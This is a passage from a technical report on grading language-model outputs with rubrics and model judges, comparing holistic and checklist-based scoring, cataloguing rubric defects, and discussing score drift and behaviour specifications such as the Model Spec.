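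The bound also explains the weights that Shen and colleagues use. The weights that minimise it are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but the edges in $\mu$ are unknown unless someone labels which responses are better. Their formula, $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, doesn't need the edges. If all three criteria in the earlier example, two of which have a correlation of 0.8, have the same edge, the best weights are 0.56, 0.56 and 1, while the formula gives 0.75, 0.75 and 1. In units of the squared edge, the fraction $(w^\top \mu)^2 / w^\top \Sigma w$ is 1.96 with equal weights, 2.07 with the formula and 2.11 with the best weights. The formula gets most of the available gain over equal weights, but that gain is small, which may be why the formula helped in some tests and not in others.

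The first assumption is harder to satisfy. A criterion that both responses meet has no edge, and one that rewards padding has a negative edge. Rubrics written from the prompt alone often contain such criteria, which may be why they can do worse than no rubric. Even when both assumptions hold, the bound doesn't cover the accuracy of a holistic verdict, so it can't show that splitting is better.

### CheckEval

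The best-known evidence for splitting comes from *CheckEval* (2024), in which Lee, Kim and colleagues attribute the instability of model judges to vague qualities and five-point scales, and replace both with a checklist. People first divide a quality such as fluency into narrower parts, including grammar and completeness, and write a yes-or-no question for each. GPT-4o then adds variations and more detailed questions. For example, a question about whether all words are spelled correctly might lead to one about proper names. A filtering step removes questions that are repetitive, that belong to another quality, or for which "yes" does not mean better. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

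People chose the narrower parts because models tended to confuse similar qualities, such as coherence and fluency. The results therefore apply to fixed checklists with considerable human input, not to criteria that a model writes for each prompt.

Lee and colleagues tested 12 judges, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4 Turbo, on news summaries and chatbot replies that people had already rated. They compared the checklist with G-Eval, which scores from 1 to 5, and with SEEval, a similar method in which the judge writes an explanation before scoring. The table gives the average rank correlation with human ratings for some of the judges. The last row is the average over all 12, calculated from the published figures.

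| Judge | Summaries, G-Eval | Summaries, CheckEval | Chatbot replies, G-Eval | Chatbot replies, CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Small | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| All 12 judges | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The checklist beat G-Eval for every judge on summaries and for 10 of the 12 on chatbot replies. Most of the gain came from judges that did badly with G-Eval. The best judges gained between 0.01 and 0.04, and some of that could come from the checklist's finer scale. A judge limited to scores from 1 to 5 gives many texts the same score, while a 20-question checklist has 21 possible scores and can rank more of them.

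Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo (2024) also report that *Check-Eval*, a separate method from *CheckEval* despite the similar name, correlates better with human judgments than G-Eval. The 12 judges in *CheckEval* are all several generations old. Newer judges gave mixed results in the tests by Qian and colleagues described earlier, although those tests used rubrics that a model wrote for each prompt.

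### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

Lee and colleagues report that *CheckEval* raised agreement between judges of similar size by an average of 0.45, but correlation with people's judgments by only about 0.08.

A checklist can raise agreement between judges in ways that have little to do with quality. If two judges answer 20 questions and disagree on one, their scores differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the smallest possible disagreement on a five-point scale is a quarter of the range. Precise questions also leave less room for interpretation, which is the purpose of the method. But judges scoring cover letters with a checklist about spelling and length would agree almost perfectly, and their scores would not show which letters deserved an interview.

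High agreement between judge models is still useful. A company that replaces its judge with a newer model wants the scores to stay comparable, and a checklist makes sudden jumps less likely. But a researcher who wants to know which of two summaries readers would prefer needs a judge that agrees with people, and the published gains in that agreement from checklists are small for good judges.

Human ratings are also an imperfect target. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) used the overall InFoBench scores, on which the experts' ratings correlated with one another at 0.35 for the easy instructions and 0.52 for the hard ones. By the standard formula for averaging raters, a correlation of 0.35 gives the average of three experts a reliability of about 0.62. Even a judge that perfectly measured what the experts had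 in common would correlate with their average at only about 0.79.

In the same study, Furuhashi and colleagues looked for the checklist items that reduced agreement with people. They started with checklists that had made the scores of a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, less like the human ones, and removed items one at a time. Removing an item brought the scores closer to the human ones in about 40% of cases. When the researchers read a sample of these unhelpful items, they found more than 85% of them reasonable, and many matched criteria that people had written for the same instructions. Either the human raters ignored some valid requirements, or the judge applied valid items badly. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a valid item can still lower agreement with people.

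### What the judge splits

The clearest evidence against a common form of decomposition comes from Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the reference supports the candidate fully, partly or not at all. An answer that is correct but leaves out part of the reference counts as partly supported. Zhang compared four ways of doing this in a single call, with instructions of similar detail:

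- The holistic judge reads a short rubric on correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, and gives one verdict.
- A judge that splits the answer lists each claim in it and checks the claim against the reference.
- A judge that splits the reference lists each claim there and checks whether the answer covers it.
- The last version does both.

ASQA is a set of ambiguous factual questions whose full answers cover several interpretations. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on 400 ASQA cases. Zhang did not run the last two methods with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

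| Judge | Holistic | Splits the answer | Splits the reference | Splits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0 | 77.8 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0 | 71.5 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0 | 56.5 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8 | 55.0 | 86.8 | 75.5 |

The holistic judge did 7.25 to 15.5 points better than the one that split the answer, and it used fewer tokens. Splitting the answer into claims fails here because the list doesn't include what the answer left out. If a user asks about two events and the answer covers only one, every claim in the answer can still be true. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer, compared with 87% when it split the reference.

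The holistic rubric mentioned completeness and the main prompt for splitting the answer did not, so the two prompts were not quite equal. Zhang also tried a splitting prompt that asked for completeness. On a sample of 50 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with that prompt, while the holistic prompts scored between 88% and 94%.

A judge that splits the reference into claims is using what this report calls an instance-specific checklist, because each claim becomes a yes-or-no criterion. Its gain of 12.5 to 21.3 points over the holistic rubric, using about 28% more tokens, is therefore one of the largest published for a checklist. The study is evidence against checking only what an answer contains, but not against rubrics in general.

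Which method was more accurate depended on the task. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, splitting the answer was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than the holistic rubric, a significant difference for two of the four judges. Checking claims one at a time suits this task because a false claim contradicts the reference directly. On QAMPARI, where answers are long lists, the holistic rubric was again more accurate, by 1.75 to 7 points.

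The ranking of the methods also depended on what counted as correct. Zhang constructed the labels automatically, using exact copies of the reference as complete answers and half of the expected answers as incomplete ones, so splitting the reference matched the way the labels were made. Zhang then labelled 60 cases by hand, more leniently. For example, one answer gave the date when the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution was ratified, while the reference also covered its passage. Zhang changed the label for this answer from "partly supported" to "supported". Under the hand labels, splitting the answer was right on one or two more cases than the holistic rubric for all three judges tested, and splitting the reference did worst. One person's labels on 60 cases can't establish which method is better, but they show that a strict checklist penalises answers that a reasonable reader would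 accept.

### How the judge receives the rubric

In their comparison on instruction following, Huynh and colleagues report results that appear to count strongly against splitting. With GPT-4o as the judge, holistic scores agreed with human holistic scores at a tau of 0.536, while yes-or-no verdicts agreed with human yes-or-no verdicts at only 0.167. Llama 3.1 70B had similar results, at 0.470 and 0.166.

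The low figures come from prompts that put all the questions into one call. When the judge answered each question in a separate call, agreement rose to 0.464 for GPT-4o and 0.445 for Llama. In a single call, the judges were heavily biased towards "yes", a shared error that violates the independence premise. Lee and colleagues also put several questions into one call and saw no noticeable difference in a pilot test, but they grouped related questions and used the same checklist for every summary.

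A smaller gap in favour of the holistic prompt remains, and part of it may come from how the correlation is calculated. The tie-adjusted version of Kendall's tau can't reach 1 when one set of scores has two values and the other has many. If people answer "yes" to half of the questions and the judge's score is a probability, a perfect judge gets about 0.71. If people used five levels equally often, a perfect judge would get about 0.89. So if Huynh and colleagues compared the answers question by question, as their description suggests, 0.464 and 0.536 are not on the same scale. Huynh and colleagues suggest instead that weighting the questions equally hurt the analytic scores. But the human yes-or-no scores they compared against are weighted equally too, so equal weighting can't explain the gap.

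Adding three scored example responses to the holistic prompt also raised GPT-4o's tau from 0.536 to 0.585 and Llama's from 0.470 to 0.578, although neither gain was statistically significant. Comparing decomposition with a bare request for a score from 1 to 5 can therefore make decomposition look better than it is.

In the same study's essay data, the effect of splitting depended on the prompt and the judge. One set of essays had a complicated holistic rubric with many scored examples. On that set, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.437 for holistic scores and 0.472 to 0.554 for scores on separate criteria, once the prompts had examples and context. On a second set, with a simpler rubric, its agreement was 0.695 for holistic scores and 0.639 to 0.698 for separate criteria. Huynh and colleagues conclude that splitting helps most when the holistic rubric is complicated. Llama's results don't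 fit this explanation, because on the first set its holistic scores agreed with people at 0.576, better than its scores on any separate criterion.

### How the verdicts become a score

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, gives the most direct advice against splitting. It compares five ways for a judge to grade against an expert rubric. The simplest uses one prompt that contains the whole rubric and asks for one score. Two others also produce a single score, but a model rewrites the rubric or a program tunes the prompt. The remaining two split the judgment. In criteria decomposition, a model turns the rubric into a tree of narrower criteria, and a program fits their weights on synthetic examples. In the list-of-items method, the judge checks each item of an existing list in a separate call, and the software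 adds up the results.

The table shows the average error against expert scores, as a share of the scale, so lower is better. "Split" means criteria decomposition for the essays and the harmful requests, and the list of items for the biology questions.

| Judge | Essays, whole | Essays, split | Harmful requests, whole | Harmful requests, split | Biology, whole | Biology, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
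| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.263 | 0.155 |

The report's main result is that a single prompt reduces error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to two weaker judges, Prometheus and GPT-4.1 nano. Those judges also used a single prompt, so this reduction doesn't measure the effect of splitting. For the essays, the gap between whole and split grading is much smaller, at 0.2 to 4.4 points.

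The largest gaps are on the harmful requests, and the aggregation rule probably explains much of them. Three people voted on whether each response carried out a harmful request, and the expert score is the number of "yes" votes, so when all three agree, the score is at one end of the scale. Suppose a response clearly carries out the request and scores 3 out of 3, and the judge finds seven of nine equally weighted criteria met. The split score is 0.78, an error of 0.22, even though the judge understood the response correctly. Average error therefore penalizes any method that avoids the ends of the scale. Using a rank correlation or a pass mark instead might have reduced the gap considerably.

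The whole-rubric prompt gave the judge the same list of criteria as the split method, with up to 22 items for the biology questions. Dev and colleagues therefore tested whether to split the grading, not whether to write a rubric. Their advice to use a single prompt by default is compatible with writing careful criteria.

### Stronger and weaker judges

On the biology questions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the whole list in one prompt, while the three smaller judges did better with one item at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell the most, from 0.263 to 0.155. Dev and colleagues think small models have trouble handling many criteria at once. The set has only 48 questions and the confidence intervals overlap, but the *CheckEval* results have a similar pattern, with large gains for some weak judges and small ones for the best.

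Splitting a judgment does not always help weaker judges more than stronger ones. On a fourth RAND set, records of AI agents ordering DNA, all five judges, large and small, had lower error with the single prompt. In Qian and colleagues' tests, rubrics that a model wrote for each prompt helped the larger judge more. In Zhang's study, splitting the answer hurt even the strongest judge, though it hurt that judge least. A weak judge may gain from simpler questions but may also answer them badly.

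Furuhashi and colleagues tried a compromise, using a checklist only when the judge seemed unsure. GPT-4o and seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters each judged every case ten times without a checklist. If a model's verdicts disagreed often enough, it judged the case again with a checklist that GPT-4o had written. It answered the checklist items and then gave its own overall verdict, with no formula to combine the answers.

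In tests on 885 pairs of responses, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, compared with the two or three that chance alone would produce at the usual threshold. Judging without any checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges. When the judges scored single responses from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any combination. No checklist type was best for every judge.

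Pairwise comparisons may benefit more from checklists because a checklist directs the judge to the differences between the two responses, while a judge scoring from 1 to 5 must still decide what a 4 means. The selective method misses consistent mistakes, because a judge that makes the same mistake ten times out of ten looks certain and never receives the checklist that might have corrected it.

### Judges and their own outputs

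Model judges sometimes favour text that they wrote or that resembles their own. A checklist could reduce this favouritism by giving the judge's stylistic preferences less influence. For example, a judge can check whether a response about chest pain mentions emergency services without considering its style. A criterion such as "communicates clearly" allows those preferences almost as much influence as an overall score does.

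None of these comparisons measured whether rubrics have this effect. In one of Zhang's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 200 cases, half of which came from its own answers. Zhang reported results separately for each model's answers but says this can't rule out self-preference.

A direct test would need two models, A and B, that each judge both models' outputs. If $S_A(B)$ is the average score that judge A gives to B's outputs, the combined favouritism is

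$$d = [S_A(A) - S_B(A)] - [S_A(B) - S_B(B)]$$

Suppose judge A gives its own outputs 0.80 and B's 0.70, while judge B gives A's outputs 0.72 and its own 0.74. A scores its own outputs 0.08 higher than B does, and B scores its own 0.04 higher than A does, so $d$ is 0.12. Researchers could calculate $d$ for holistic and rubric scores on the same outputs. They would have to divide each $d$ by the spread of the scores, because a checklist that squeezes all scores together would lower $d$ without making the judge fairer. They would also need human ratings to find out which judge was closer to the truth.

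Such a test should include rubrics written by people or by a third model. If model A writes the criteria, they can reflect its preferences, and even an independent, neutral judge that applies them would carry those preferences into its scores.

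## Defects in rubrics and how to detect them

A rubric can produce scores that are consistent but wrong. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from the Thai bar exam. One candidate reached the right conclusion but never named Section 1023/1, the legal provision that decided the case. One examiner gave the answer 1 point because of the omission, another gave it 7 because they thought the provision was implicit, and a third gave it 8. Claude 4.6 Opus gave it 5.5, Gemini gave it 6, and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5.

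The models agreed with each other on this answer much more than the examiners did, but that doesn't settle whether a candidate has to name the provision. The models' scores were close to the examiners' average of 5.3, a mark that no examiner would have given. Someone has to decide how many marks naming the provision is worth and write that into the rubric.

### Clearer wording without better scores

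Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearing up ambiguous criteria makes scores more valid. Five judges from three companies graded news summaries, medical responses and chatbot replies that people had already rated. Han and Kim then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, without using any human ratings. As a control, they had it rewrite the same number of other criteria.

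On the summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). Rewriting the other criteria left it at 0.572. The rank correlation with experts' ratings did not change detectably, going from 0.501 to 0.494. On the medical responses and chatbot replies, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with the experts clearly improved.

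Disagreement shows where judges read a criterion differently, but not which reading the human raters had in mind. Suppose a criterion asks for "relevant details" and only some judges count background information as relevant. Whichever reading the editor chooses, the judges will then agree, even if it is the wrong one. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous criteria and a small set of human ratings to resolve them. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, so the gain in agreement might be smaller on a more varied panel.

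### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Aich and colleagues' RIFT taxonomy divides rubric defects into nine failure modes. Three experts wrote open-ended comments on real rubrics, GPT-5.2 grouped the comments into candidate failure modes, and the experts revised the list over several rounds, using 85 rubrics in all. The first three modes in the table mainly harm reliability, and the other six harm validity. Most of the examples are adapted from the experts' annotation guide.

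| Failure mode | Faulty criterion or rubric | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The letter is professional" | "The letter has a greeting and a sign-off and contains no insults" |
| Ungrounded verification | "The invoice totals are correct", with no list of totals | Give the judge the correct total for each invoice |
| Non-atomic criteria | 10 points for "urges an emergency call, explains the urgency and asks about symptoms" | Three criteria worth 5, 2 and 3 points |
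| Missing criteria | A user wants a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone and spelling | Add criteria for the length and the subject line |
| Misalignment | "Includes five academic citations", for a haiku about winter | "Is about winter" |
| Rigidity | "Uses the pandas library", when the user wanted any Python code that reads a file | "Reads the file correctly" |
| Redundancy | 5 points each for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" | One criterion for clarity |
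| Hackability | "Lists at least ten advantages" | "Each advantage is distinct and applies to the user's situation" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | In a decision memo, 5 points for the filename and 1 for the right recommendation | 5 points for the recommendation and 1 for the filename |

Repairing one fault can introduce another. A rude letter without insults could pass the repaired criterion on professionalism, and a good letter with an unusual ending could fail it. The guide therefore accepts subjective words like "professional" if the rubric explains them with examples or a rule, which is often better than removing them. Vague wording causes similar trouble in developers' written specifications.

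Criteria can depend on each other without being redundant. An output that isn't valid JSON can't have the required keys, but "the output is valid JSON" and "the output has the required keys" measure different things. The guide also refers annotators to two labels, "self-contradictory" and "low signal", that are not on its list of nine. Both describe real problems. For example, a rubric that rewards both covering twelve topics and staying under 50 words is self-contradictory, and it is hard to place under any of the nine.

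### Measuring whether a criterion belongs

Aich and colleagues also calculate numbers, which they call signals, that should move when a rubric has one of these faults. The content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975, uses a panel of $N$ experts who each label a criterion essential or not. If $n_e$ of them call it essential, then

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the experts call the criterion essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none do. With five experts, three votes for "essential" give (3 − 2.5) / 2.5, or 0.2.

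Failure score retention measures whether a response can fail something essential and still score well. It considers only criteria with a positive ratio. For each of them, it calculates the share of the score that a response keeps if it fails that criterion and satisfies all the others, and it reports the largest share. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $C$ is the set of essential criteria, then

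$$\text{FSR} = \max_{i \in C}\left(1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}\right)$$

Here is how the chest-pain rubric might fare with a panel of five:

| Criterion | Points | "Essential" votes | CVR | Score kept after failing only this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services | +5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Asks about other symptoms | +3 | 2 | −0.2 | not counted |
| Explains the urgency | +2 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
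| Names a diagnosis as certain | −4 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.71 |

The average CVR is 0.4 and the failure score retention is 0.86. The weights add up to 14 because the formula gives credit for avoiding a fault. The weights also seem to need work, since explaining the urgency earns fewer points than asking about symptoms but got twice as many votes. A third signal is the rank correlation of 0.4 between the sizes of the weights and the CVRs.

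A high failure score retention isn't always a defect. A rubric with 20 equally weighted essential criteria has a value of 0.95 even if every weight is right, because each criterion carries only 5% of the score. The 60 expert-written rubrics that Aich and colleagues studied also averaged 0.95. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing rubrics of similar length.

The CVR is calculated only for criteria in the rubric, so it can't detect criteria the author left out. If the chest-pain rubric lost its emergency criterion, the CVRs of the other three criteria would stay the same.

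### Identifying faults from their signals

To test the signals, Aich and colleagues deliberately introduced faults, one at a time, into 60 expert-written rubrics. Half came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote, merged or duplicated criteria, and a program deleted criteria to create the "missing" cases. Applying eight faults at 50% strength to all 60 rubrics gave 480 variants, and repeating the process at 25% and 75% strength on 15 of the rubrics brought the total to 720. The researchers tested the ninth fault, miscalibrated weighting, separately.

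GPT-5.5 then did the scoring for 17 signals on each rubric. A simple statistical classifier predicted the fault from the change in each signal between the original rubric and the damaged one. On the half-strength variants, it was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most of its errors confused subjective language with ungrounded verification, or misalignment with rigidity. Merging each pair into one category raised its accuracy to 89.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, given the rubric and the task and told to name the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time.

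The comparison is not quite fair to the model, because the classifier had learned from labelled examples and could compare each damaged rubric with its original, which the model never saw. Having the original helps a lot in identifying the fault. Deleting half the criteria shortened rubrics by 7.3 criteria on average, duplicating half lengthened them by 7.3, merging shortened them by 3.9, and the other faults left the length unchanged. Comparing lengths alone would be enough to recognise three of the eight faults, and guessing among the other five would bring accuracy to about 50%.

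Someone checking a new rubric has no original to compare it with. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing defects would then require typical values from many other rubrics, but they did not test how accurate that would be.

The model found faults in 82% of the undamaged expert rubrics and missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification. Some of those faults may have been real, because "undamaged" means only that the researchers had not added any. But a model that criticises so many expert rubrics isn't much help in finding the bad ones.

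Some signals also measured how severe the damage was. For hackability, the average CVR fell by about 0.16 for every additional 10% of criteria that the researchers damaged. Merging criteria made a rubric worse but raised its average relevance score, because a merged criterion touches on more of the task. A model trained to write rubrics with high average relevance would therefore learn to write long, bundled criteria.

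### Simulated experts and backwards weights

Aich and colleagues also checked the weights in the 60 original rubrics. In 12 of them, every criterion had the same CVR, so there was no ranking to compare with the weights. In 10 of the other 48, the weights correlated negatively with the panel's votes, meaning that criteria the panel considered less essential tended to carry more points.

The paper's abstract credits this judgment to "an expert panel", but GPT-5.5 simulated all the experts. For each task, it wrote one-line profiles of five experts based on the instructions, such as a heart specialist and a documentation auditor for a review of ambulance records. It then voted as each expert.

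This matters little for the experiment with damaged rubrics, because the researchers knew which fault they had introduced and the simulated panel only had to react to it. In a further check, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-5.5, and the average CVR fell by similar amounts for the three faults tested.

The finding about backwards weights has no such independent check. If a paramedic gives a criterion 8 points and a model playing a paramedic calls it inessential, either could be right, but only the paramedic has done the job. Five votes from one model are also far from independent. By the formula in the last section, five votes with an average correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent votes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that models checking other models can come to agree with one another while moving away from human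 judgment.

Chance could also account for the number of backwards rubrics. Judging from the deletion figures, the rubrics had about 15 criteria each, and a rank correlation over 15 items has a standard error of roughly 0.27. The average correlation across the 48 rubrics was 0.195. If that were the true correlation for every rubric, about 11 of the 48 would still come out negative. The result therefore gives no reason to think that experts write two kinds of rubric, sound and backwards.

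On average, experts' weights agreed only slightly with what the simulated panel rated essential. Finding out which was wrong would require a panel of real practitioners. Even then, a vote on whether something is essential doesn't measure how important it is. Everyone might rate both the emergency call and the explanation of urgency essential, but still want the call to count for more.

### Faults that appear only in use

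Some faults are hard to find by reading a rubric. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a column of sales totals added to a spreadsheet without changing the other sheets. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the totals are right and that no other sheet has changed. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the numbers. Both get full marks, but only the formulas will update when the sales figures change. A third attempt restyles a header on another sheet, and the rubric doesn't make clear whether that counts as a change.

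RubricCraft, a system from Microsoft, therefore has models attempt the task, grades the attempts and looks for four patterns:

- Good attempts fail a criterion, which suggests that the criterion is unfair.
- Attempts differ in an important way that no criterion mentions.
- Every attempt gets the same verdict on a criterion.
- The verdict on a criterion changes when the judge repeats it.

The third pattern only suggests a defect. A criterion against recommending a double dose of warfarin, for example, should stay even if every attempt meets it.

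Hasanbeig and colleagues tested RubricCraft on 259 spreadsheet tasks with reference solutions. Its rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet. But RubricCraft was also given the differences between the original and correct spreadsheets, and its first drafts did about as well as its finished rubrics. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore credit the gain to the elaborate prompt and reference solution used to write the first draft, not to the repairs. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the prompt and the reference solution. In this test, RubricCraft had only one model's attempt to learn from.

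When given attempts by three different models, the system repaired rubrics that it had previously accepted. Model reviewers audited 19 of these repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 to be harmful and 4 to be neutral. They also found that the reference solution itself was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. Some of the harmful repairs accepted a mistake that all three models had made, because comparing attempts reveals only the requirements on which the attempts differ.

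### Criteria that change as graders read

People discover criteria in the same way. The nurse in an earlier section added two requirements to her rubric after reading five cover letters. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). As Hasanbeig and colleagues summarise that work, people need criteria to grade outputs, but the grading changes their criteria, and some criteria make sense only in relation to the outputs seen so far.

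*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that helps users develop scoring rules from examples instead of writing them all in advance. The paper argues that finding criteria in the examples isn't enough, because a scoring rule has to cover every input. Users have to work out what the outputs that deserve a 4 have in common and what separates them from those that deserve a 3. The rules need more exceptions as the outputs become more varied.

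Changing standards also make scores from different dates hard to compare. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, with the same control ideas in both to correct for drift. Suppose a rater gives a control idea 5 in the first wave and 4 in the second, while the AI-generated ideas in each wave get 4.5. The rater has become stricter by one point, so the corrected second rating is 5.5 and the new ideas are better than the old ones. This assumes that the rater became stricter by the same amount about every kind of idea.

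*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who assessed chatbot answers over several rounds. They grew more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. They often confused one criterion with another, and in one case they valued length and apparent effort above factual accuracy. When graders change their criteria, they may have learned something or made a mistake, so it helps to record the reason for each change.

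A model judge's scores can drift when somebody edits its instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this with two prompts that list the same qualities and use the same 0-to-4 scale. The stricter prompt reserves 4 for flawless work and requires the lower score in borderline cases. If a company switched to the stricter prompt without announcing it, its chatbot would suddenly seem to get worse. Regrading a fixed set of old outputs after every change to the judge or the rubric would expose the problem.

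### Small changes of wording

Even the numbering of levels can affect verdicts. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on graded scales but kept the description of each level, so that 1 might mean "fully supported" and 5 "unsupported". It then converted the scores back and compared them with the judge's original scores. If a judge follows only the descriptions, these should agree as often as two gradings of the same outputs on the original scale. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement was never higher after the reversal than between two such gradings, and every judge was affected to some degree. Some of the drops were small, and a scale on which 1 is the best score is unusual enough to confuse people too. The safest choice is to let higher numbers mean better work.

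Negative phrasing causes more serious errors. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user follow-up questions. Han and Kim gave five judges a response that consisted entirely of a follow-up question, and two marked the criterion as met. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response should fail but still returned "met". Assigning negative points to the criterion "asks the user a follow-up question" would make it simpler to judge, because the judge would not have to process a negation.

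The 2026 paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested larger changes by having a small model, Mistral-7B, reverse the meaning of HealthBench criteria. The judge changed its verdict on only 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's. The paper counts every unchanged verdict as an error, but some may have been correct. If the criterion "tells the user to call emergency services" becomes "tells the user not to call emergency services", a response that never mentions them fails both. Only a strict negation, such as "does not tell the user to call", should always flip the verdict. Such cases would have to be very common, though, to explain all the unchanged verdicts.

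An edit can also help one judge and hurt another. When Huynh and colleagues added examples and background to the word-choice criterion for one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 0.452 to 0.554, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.547 to 0.507. Anyone who changes the judge therefore needs to test the wording again.

### Whether a flawed rubric can still rank models

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators trained in grading business-school cases wrote separate rubrics for the same questions, with an average of 10.7 criteria. Two annotators' rubrics typically differed by 3.6 criteria, and on one case their scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The paper still considers its automatic grading suitable for tracking relative progress. It takes the view that a rubric's strictness cancels out when every model answers the same questions, and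 it reports that the annotators accepted nearly all of the automatic rubrics and scores when they reviewed them. However, approving a score after seeing it is an easier test than producing the same score independently.

The argument works for faults that affect all models equally, but several of the nine affect some models more than others. Suppose model A gives the correct dose in 95% of its answers and meets 70% of the other criteria, while model B gives the correct dose in 60% and meets 80% of the others. If the rubric has no criterion on the dose, B wins 0.80 to 0.70. If the dose has half the weight, A wins 0.825 to 0.70. Hackable criteria also affect models unequally, because they favour whichever model writes the longest lists.

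A scoring fault that preserves the order of individual responses can still reverse the order of two models' average scores. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulates judges that are too harsh, too generous or avoid the ends of the scale, all of which keep individual scores in the right order. If a harsh judge squares each true score, however, it can rank models wrongly. Suppose model A deserves 0.5 on both of two questions, and model B deserves 0.1 and 0.8. A's true average is higher, at 0.50 to B's 0.45, but the harsh judge's averages are 0.25 for A and 0.325 for B.

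A wide score gap between models doesn't prove that a rubric ranks them correctly. In the spreadsheet tests, the simpler rubrics separated the best and worst models by an average of 10.2 points, compared with 4.9 for RubricCraft's, but they also passed more wrong outputs. Most of the wider gap came from debugging tasks, where the simpler rubrics graded one model far above the other two.

A better test than agreement between judges who share a rubric is to have two people or two different models write rubrics independently, grade the same outputs with both, and compare the rankings. In *Prosa*, three judges agreed on the order of all 16 models, but they all used the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't show whether the order would hold under a different rubric. If the order holds under both rubrics, the benchmark can support a claim about which model is better, but it still can't show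 that the better model is good enough to give medical advice.

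## Judging a model's conduct against a written specification

Developers also grade models against behaviour specifications, which describe how a developer wants its model to act in every kind of conversation but weren't written as rubrics. OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it often since, and Anthropic has published Claude's Constitution. Someone first has to work out what such a document requires in the case at hand, so a judge can't check it item by item as it does with the chest-pain rubric.

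### How a specification differs from a rubric

A specification has to cover prompts that nobody has written yet, so its principles are general and often conditional, unlike a rubric criterion such as "tells the user to call emergency services", which fits one prompt. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, counted 405 rules in the Model Spec of August 2026, each with a condition and a required behaviour.

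A rubric usually weighs competing requirements against one another, whereas the Model Spec ranks them. Every principle and instruction has one of five levels of authority (root, system, developer, user and guideline), and in a conflict the higher level takes precedence. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users and developers can't override the top two levels, which contain the hard rules. Most other principles are defaults that they can change. For example, a user's request to be made fun of outranks the default against abuse, so the criterion "Is not abusive" would be wrong for that conversation even though it suits most others.

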